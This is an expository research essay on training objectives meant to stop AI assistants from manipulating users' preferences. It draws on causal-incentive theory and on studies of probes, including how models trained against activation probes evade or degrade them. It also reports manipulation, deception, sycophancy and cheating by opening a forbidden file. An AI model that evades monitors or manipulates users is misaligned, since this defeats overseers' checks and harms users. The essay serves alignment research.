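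The method fails over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues rely on a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, under which experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect if the action influences an event that affects the reward along both a permitted path and a blocked one. A user's reply is such an event, because it affects the rest of the conversation directly and writing it may also change what she wants. Computing the score requires her reply to the candidate for the permitted path and her reply to the default for the blocked one, but a real person gives only one of them.

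Suppose, with invented numbers, that the candidate message and the default would each get a warm reply from half of all users. Anyone who replies warmly acquires a new taste. The assistant receives a reward of 10 for each user who has both replied warmly and acquired the taste, and 0 for everyone else. An experiment would find an average reward of 5 for either message.

The path-specific score combines a user's reply to the candidate with the taste she would have had after the default. If the same people would reply warmly to both messages, the score is 5. If the people who would reply warmly to the candidate are exactly those who would not reply warmly to the default, nobody has both the warm reply and the new taste, so the score is 0. No experiment can tell these two populations apart, because each user sees only one message. Showing her both wouldn't help, because the first would change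 her before she read the second.

With a simulator, designers can reset the user, restore the same random numbers, run the other message and compute the score from both replies. This works only because the simulator's design already specifies how the two replies are related. One simulator could give a score of 5 and another 0, and both could still match every experiment ever run. If designers drew the baseline taste and the reply independently, they would get 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is wrong for both populations.

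Farquhar and colleagues accept that such estimates will sometimes be inaccurate, but all their baselines still remove the incentive, because the substituted value doesn't depend on the candidate message. With an inaccurate baseline, the assistant may cater to tastes the user doesn't have, but it still gains nothing by changing the tastes the baseline covers. A fixed-state baseline avoids the problem of the two replies, since designers read the value before either message. Designers would still need a simulator, because nobody can hold a real person's taste fixed while she reads.

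### Freezing a model of the user

Designers can avoid much of this machinery by using the frozen preference model that Everitt and colleagues proposed for the recommender of political and apolitical posts. The recommender is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so it no longer gains from changing her opinions but still gains from showing her posts she would originally have liked. In the two-turn example, a model frozen before the first turn would score the second turn at 6, so the nudge would not be the highest-scoring option.

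*Discovering Agents* (2022) adds that this depends on where the model came from. Designers usually fit such models to past clicks, so if people had reacted differently to what they saw, the fitted model would reward different posts. If earlier users clicked eagerly after being nudged, a model that reads the whole history of an interaction could learn that a nudge followed by easy content earns 4 and then 10. The nudge is then worth 14 again, even though the model's weights never change during training. Designers therefore have to freeze the preferences that the model uses for scoring, and freezing its weights doesn't guarantee that.

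Keeping preferences frozen for a long time has its own drawback. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of choosing which of a person's changing preferences should count. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that scores everything by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps pushing once he is miserable.

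Carroll, Foote and their co-authors describe this as an incentive to influence Derek's preferences, because they count an incentive whenever every optimal policy changes how preferences develop, compared with doing nothing. This seems to contradict Everitt and colleagues because the two papers define incentives differently. Derek is still miserable, but under Everitt and colleagues' definition the system has no instrumental control incentive over his new aversion to poetry, because the aversion earns it no reward.

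Taking a new reading before each decision, as the fixed-state baseline does, solves part of the problem. In the same analysis, a system that always plans by Derek's current preferences stops encouraging him once he dislikes being a poet. In another example, Bob is a conspiracy theorist who wants more conspiracy content, and he gets it both from a system that plans by his original preferences and from one that updates them. If Bob happens to lose interest, the first system tries to win him back, while the second leaves him alone.

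Carroll, Foote and colleagues also consider allowing influence only when it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to hold. This rule protects both men, but only because it makes the system do nothing.

### Ordinary reward models and live feedback

Standard chatbot training already partly resembles training with a frozen preference model. Paid annotators compare replies, designers fit a reward model to their judgements, and the reward model stays fixed while the assistant trains. The annotators never see what the assistant writes during this training, so it can't change what they want. If the designers also score each reply separately, training favors serving the user, which scores 6 in the first turn, over the two-turn nudge, which scores 4.

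The resemblance is weaker within a single reply, because the reply can influence annotators before they rate it. If flattery or a confident tone sways them, the reward model learns to predict the ratings they give after being influenced. Carroll, Foote and colleagues therefore liken standard training on human feedback to scoring everything by a person's final preferences, though they also list this training among the objectives that look only one step ahead.

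Designers could bring ordinary training closer to a path-specific objective without interpretability by asking annotators to judge every turn of a longer conversation against what the user said she wanted at the start. This would work only for stated preferences, and annotators might find it hard to ignore how pleased she seems by the end.

Scoring one reply at a time does not always stop a system from influencing the person either. Clickbait earns reward immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. In one case that Carroll, Foote and their co-authors constructed, influencing the person is advantageous to the system only if it plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead.

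Training on live user feedback can reward a model for changing its users, which a fixed reward model prevents. Williams and colleagues say this feedback appeals to companies because it is free, follows what keeps people using the product, and allows more personalisation. Developers collect ratings of the latest model, train on them, release the result and collect more. The old version may already have changed the people who rate the new one, and any enthusiastic ratings that result go into the next round of training. Keeping the reward model fixed within each round doesn't prevent this. Each release works like a round of selection in the simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike.

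In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had safety training and rarely behaved that way. But each simulated conversation began with a new user, so these results can't show how much a change in a user's tastes would carry over from one round to the next.

Designers would have to correct live ratings before using them in a path-specific objective. A user's rating reflects her preferences after the message, but the objective requires the rating she would have given with her baseline preferences. A located variable could provide a reading of her preferences from before the message, though designers would still need a model of how ratings depend on preferences.

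### Deception games and language models

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, applied a path-specific objective to deception in two small games. They used the definition of deception from *Honesty is the Best Policy*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in which one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. Belief is defined by behaviour, so an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently on observing that it was false.

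In one game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. An opponent sees whether the defender holds its ground or retreats, and wants to attack only a weak one. The defender earns 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which for a weak defender is retreating. A weak defender that bluffs by holding its ground avoids an attack and earns 2, while one that retreats is attacked and earns 1, so ordinary training produces the bluff. Path-specific training removes the defender's influence on the opponent's decision. A weak defender then earns 1 more by retreating than by bluffing, whatever the opponent does, so it learns to be honest.

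In the other game, an agent sees a number and reports it to a partner, who has to bet on it. The agent earns reward only through the partner's bet, and one time in ten it would earn more from a wrong bet. The path-specific objective removed both the incentive to lie and the incentive to tell the truth, so the agent learned nothing. An assistant that is useful only because it informs people would have the same problem if its designers protected everything its answers influence.

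Sahbane and colleagues had more success with shielding, which checks each improved policy for deception and rejects any that fail. Their agent learned the best honest policy in both games. The check tried every possible situation, which is feasible in a game with a handful of them. It also required a safe policy to start from. Both games last a single step, and the variable they protected was the other player's visible decision, so they did not have to locate it inside a model.

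A literature search turned up no study that has trained a language model on a path-specific objective with a located variable.

The advice setting from Williams and colleagues would be a sensible place to test the objective, because the simulated user's decision about the harmful activity affects her later ratings. Researchers could record what she would decide after a neutral reply, impose that decision in the simulation, and train on the resulting ratings. This would show whether the objective works when the decision is known exactly. They could then replace the known decision with one read from the assistant's activations and measure how much of the manipulation returns.

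## What optimisation does once a variable is located

Protecting a located variable can fail in two ways. An assistant that no longer gains from changing one aspect of a person's preferences may start to change another, even if the probe is perfect. Training may also move information about those preferences away from where the probe reads it in the network, which can happen without any change in the preferences themselves.

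### When one way of gaining is closed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a news app gains 1 point for each unit it adds to a reader's taste for political stories and 0.9 for each unit it adds to her habit of checking the app. The designers have located the variable for her taste but not the one for her habit. Let x be the app's influence on her taste and y its influence on her habit. One unit of effort produces one unit of either influence.

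If each kind of influence has its own cost, equal to half the square of the effort, the app maximises

x − x²/2 + 0.9y − y²/2

The app's best choice is x = 1 and y = 0.9, for a total influence of 1.9. If the designers protect the taste, the app gains nothing from x and sets it to 0. The terms containing y don't change, so the app still chooses y = 0.9, and total influence falls to 0.9.

Now suppose the app has a single unit of effort to divide between the taste and the habit, perhaps because it can send only one notification a day. It puts all its effort into the taste, which yields a slightly larger gain. Once the designers protect the taste, the app puts all its effort into the habit instead. Total influence stays at 1, and the app loses only a tenth of its gain.

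Many real cases probably lie in between. We can represent such a case by adding a penalty of xy/2 to the first case, so that working on one aspect increases the penalty for working on the other.

| Costs | Taste, before | Habit, before | Total, before | Total, after (all habit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| Partly shared | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.27 | 0.90 |
| One unit to divide | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

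With partly shared costs, protecting the taste reduces total influence but raises influence on the habit by about 70 per cent.

Rerouting therefore depends on whether the channels compete for something scarce, such as the top slot in a feed, the length of a reply or the user's patience. Total influence is also only a rough guide to harm. If influence on a user's habits does twice as much damage as the same amount of influence on their tastes, protecting their tastes can double the damage by shifting influence to their habits, even though the total stays the same.

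There is little evidence about which case is typical. In the recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty, and loyalty drifted at about the same rate as before. This fits the case where influencing each variable takes separate effort, but the simulated recommender builds loyalty by showing people what they like, so it had little effort to divert. The booking assistant, which switched from lying to discouraging trips, is evidence for the other case.

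In a simulator, designers could train one system with the protection and one without, then compare how much the unprotected aspects shift. With real users, they would have to measure aspects of preference they had failed to locate. A questionnaire before and after a few weeks of use might detect changes in some of these, because people can report a new habit even if no probe covers it.

### Subtracting for a change or scoring with a substitute

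Designers can use a located variable to penalise changes in a user's preference. They probe the variable before and after a message and reduce the reward if the reading has moved. Suppose a manipulative message earns 4 more than an honest one, and the penalty is 5 per unit of movement. If the manipulation moves the reading by one unit, it ends up 1 below the honest message. If another version changes the user just as much but moves the reading by only 0.2, the penalty is 1 and it ends up 3 above the honest message, so training favours manipulation that the probe underestimates.

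In the causal diagram, one arrow runs from the message to the second reading and another from the second reading to the reward, so the assistant can have an instrumental control incentive over the reading itself.

Under a path-specific objective with a fixed-state baseline, the designers take one reading, before the message, and score every candidate with it. Both versions of the manipulation therefore lose the 4 points, whether or not a probe would have detected the change. The assistant has no incentive to fool the measurement, but it keeps any incentive it had to influence aspects that the measurement doesn't cover.

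This argument holds for a single message, but it can fail over several turns if designers score a message's effects with readings taken after it. Suppose they take a new reading before each message, score each turn with the latest reading, and credit the first message with the total. The first message can then influence the second reading, and in the two-turn example the nudge would be worth 14 again. Designers can use a new reading to score the second message, but they have to score every turn credited to the first message with the reading taken before that message.

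The argument also assumes that training can't alter the reading, which isn't automatic if the reading comes from the network under training. Let m be a message, z̄ the reading and R the score that depends on both. When the designers adjust the network's weights to raise the average score, the adjustment has two parts:

∇E[R] = E[R · ∇log P(m)] + E[(∂R/∂z̄) · ∇z̄]

The first part makes high-scoring messages more likely. The second pushes the reading towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. An assistant could then improve its score by representing every user as happy with short, flattering replies. Designers can remove the second part by treating z̄ as a fixed number during the update. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make the same split for penalties on a probe's score in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, and their experiments suggest that it matters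 a good deal.

Treating the reading as fixed isn't enough if designers train by selection, copying whichever networks score best. If each network supplies its own reading, a network that represents its users as easily pleased will score well and get copied. This problem didn't arise in the recommender simulation because the substituted preferences came from the simulation's own table. Chatbot designers would need to use the same reader for every network they compare.

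The two designs also fail differently if the probe breaks and gives the same reading for everyone. A penalty on movement disappears, so the assistant can again gain reward by manipulating users, without any warning. Under a baseline, the assistant serves everyone as though they had the same tastes, but it still gains nothing by changing those tastes. Users would probably complain about bad service sooner than they would notice that their tastes had changed. However, the designers might respond to the complaints by adding live ratings to the reward, which would restore the incentive to manipulate.

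### What happens to a probe that training uses

Most experiments on training with probes use them to discourage an unwanted behaviour, and none of the experiments below substitutes a baseline value. These experiments are still the best available evidence on whether a located variable survives training. Models trained against activation monitors can learn to avoid triggering them.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of using probes on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. In the first, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and a probe picked the most and least toxic. Preference training then made the model favour the less toxic reply. The probe only supplied labels, so training didn't adjust the activations to change its score. For comparison, they also ran this method with a text classifier in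 place of the probe.

The second method, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to reproduce example toxic comments, with the probe's toxicity score added to the training loss. Here the training did adjust the activations to lower the score.

Probe scores in the table are AUC, so 0.5 is chance level. Held-out probes were not used in training, and retrained probes were fitted afterwards.

| Training | Signal | Toxic replies (%) | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
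|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Text classifier | 11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference | One probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference | Ten probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised | No probe | 38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised | One probe | 35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised | Ten probes | 35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Preference training reduced toxicity from 23 per cent and kept it detectable. Surprisingly, probes did worse after training with the text classifier, even though that training did not use a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to match a probe's preferences helps preserve the features that the probe uses. This is a guess, and the evidence is thin: they ran each condition once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11 and 14 per cent is three replies.

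After supervised fine-tuning with a penalty based on one probe, the model partly evaded that probe. The probe's AUC ended at 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, but a retrained probe reached 0.973. Toxicity was only three points lower with the penalty than without it.

Wehner and Fritz think that the scores mostly shrank while keeping their order, so resetting the probe's threshold would restore much of its accuracy. For a preference variable, this shrinkage would be a bigger problem than the AUC would indicate, because a baseline requires the size of each preference, not just a ranking of users. If every reading shrank by half, the AUC would stay the same, but the objective would treat every user as caring half as much.

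### Pushing on the activations or only on the text

Training through probes achieved more in a larger experiment when the probes were updated during training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) used probes as the only signal for making models less harmful or more honest, apart from a term that kept each model close to its original version. With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. With probes that were repeatedly updated, harmfulness fell much further. On a test of whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

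Libon and colleagues fitted probes from scratch after training. These detected harmfulness with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 and dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, close to the figures before training. They take this as evidence against a well-known warning by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" because it could ruin the tools.

But a new probe can work after the original has failed. Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, repeated the harmfulness experiment. The original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not they kept updating the training probe. A new linear probe reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86. When they used the same probe only to reward or penalise the text, without adjusting the activations directly, the original probe's AUC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86.

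The same pattern appeared in a number puzzle where a model could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15 per cent to 100 per cent within ten updates. A penalty based on a probe nearly eliminated the cheating, however the penalty was applied. When training also adjusted the activations to lower the probe's score, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 57 per cent, close to guessing. Otherwise it stayed between 87 and 90 per cent. Retrained probes reached 97 to 98 per cent accuracy.

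These results support treating a preference reading as a fixed number during updates. The puzzle also shows that checking behaviour isn't enough. The cheating stopped even in the runs that ruined the probe, so a team that looked only at behaviour would have had no reason to replace the probe.

Training on a probe's score also does not specify what a good reply looks like. Libon and colleagues' harmlessness models rarely refused outright. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" is a delicious dish. Many other replies, particularly from one of the models, were broken text. An assistant trained only to keep a preference reading steady might do so by giving useless replies, whereas a path-specific objective still rewards it for serving the user.

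Preferences also differ from toxicity in that, under a path-specific objective, the assistant still gets more reward when it knows what the user wants, so it has a response incentive over her preferences. Training should therefore keep the information somewhere in the network, but the objective doesn't reward keeping it where a probe reads it.

Fel and colleagues' sycophancy experiment illustrates how a model can have information without acting on it. Preference training had made OLMo 3 more likely to give in when users challenged its answers, although a judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1 per cent of the training pairs. Filtering out suspicious pairs helped only slightly. Fel and colleagues instead penalised how much the model's preference between two replies depended on an internal sycophancy direction. This kept sycophancy near its level before preference training while preserving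 the gains in other abilities. The model still encoded sycophancy afterwards, as the original direction's AUC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931 and a refitted probe detected sycophancy perfectly.

The same penalty would be unsuitable for a preference variable because it discourages the model from basing its choice on the variable at all, and an assistant should base its replies on what its user wants. The penalty would remove this response incentive, which a path-specific objective is meant to preserve.

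### Drift that nobody rewards

Training unrelated to a probe can also make it unreliable. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, updated the models in routine ways, and retested the unchanged probes. The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and whether a prompt calls for refusal. Across 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update and layer, Duan counted how often the AUC dropped by at least 0.05.

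Storing a model's weights less precisely to save memory lowered the probes' performance in about 2 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning by training small added components did so in 43 per cent of cases, and fine-tuning a model already stored at low precision did so in 54 per cent. Nobody had rewarded the models for avoiding the probes. Retraining the probes recovered most of the lost performance, so in most cases the information had shifted rather than disappeared.

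The subject of the training had a less predictable effect. Fine-tuning a model to remove private information damaged the privacy probes most, but safety training left the refusal probes fairly stable. So we can't predict whether training an assistant to serve people's preferences would damage a preference probe.

This drift would affect a path-specific objective even though the objective gives no incentive to cause it. Every score depends on the probe's reading, and each round of training makes the next reading a little less trustworthy. If a probe was 90 per cent accurate on the original assistant, that is little evidence of its accuracy ten thousand updates later.

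Designers may get a more stable reading by choosing carefully where in the text to take it. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that ordinary post-training had little effect on the results of probing the text itself for information about its authorship, but reorganised that information at the position where the model starts its answer. In four of six model families, the information at that position became harder to read for at least one collection of texts. If preferences behave like authorship, designers should read them from the user's own words. Belief self-distillation takes its user vector from the last position in the conversation, which may be less stable.

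### Retraining, holding out and freezing

Retraining the probe worked in most of these experiments, but it requires new labels, which are easy to get for toxicity. For preferences, researchers often use the model's own answers about its user as labels, and further training may change those answers. A retrained probe could then agree perfectly with the answers after both had moved away from what the user wants. Duan's repair corrects for the shift in activations without using labels, and in a targeted test it restored all 111 probes that needed repair. This makes it appealing for preferences, but it has been tried only on routine updates, not on training that optimises against a probe.

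Searching more often for the direction to remove can hide information from a linear probe without erasing it from the network. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed the direction that carried a piece of information and then let training continue. When they searched for a new direction at intervals of 20 steps or more, a linear probe could recover the information well between removals. When they searched at intervals of 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe recovered almost nothing, yet the network still used the information and a nonlinear probe recovered nearly all of it. This was one run of a toy model, but it means that a failed linear probe doesn't prove that a network has lost the information.

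Fel and colleagues therefore propose checking in stages. Designers start with the original probe, then fit a new linear probe and then a nonlinear one at the same layer, and then try other layers. As a last resort, they use a different model to judge the text, but this gives no evidence of what the trained network represents. Each stage is more likely than the last to find the information, but a more flexible probe is also more likely to compute the answer itself, the problem control tasks were meant to detect.

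A held-out probe gives designers a check that training hasn't directly used. In the toxicity study, the ten probes pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25, so they were less likely to share every weakness. But held-out probes still read the same network, so they can all fail together if training moves the information, as they partly did after training with the text classifier. Acting on a held-out probe also makes it less useful as a check. If designers discard every training run that the probe flags, they select for networks that it doesn't flag.

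Reading preferences from a frozen copy of the original assistant avoids both the second part of the update and the drift. The copy processes the conversation up to the assistant's next message, and designers use its reading to score candidates for that message. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiment, training with a frozen reader cut harmfulness from about 0.7 to 0.01, and the original probe still worked on the trained model. The trained models also refused 14 to 20 per cent of safe requests. The assistant can still learn to write text that the frozen reader scores wrongly. With longer training, the models in the experiment produced long moralising passages that the reader scored as harmless.

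A baseline value is read before the candidate message, so the message can't exploit that weakness. Earlier messages in the same conversation could still distort the frozen copy's readings, especially if the trained assistant writes in a style that was absent from the copy's training data. The copy may also represent users less accurately than the trained assistant does.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argues in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026) that it would be a mistake not to study such methods. He doesn't claim to know whether using them on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, and he expects them to be hard to fit into current training systems. For preference variables, a sensible early experiment would train one assistant with a penalty on movement and another with a baseline value, using the same probe and the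 same simulated users. Researchers could then compare how much the users' true preferences moved and check whether the original probe still recovered them.
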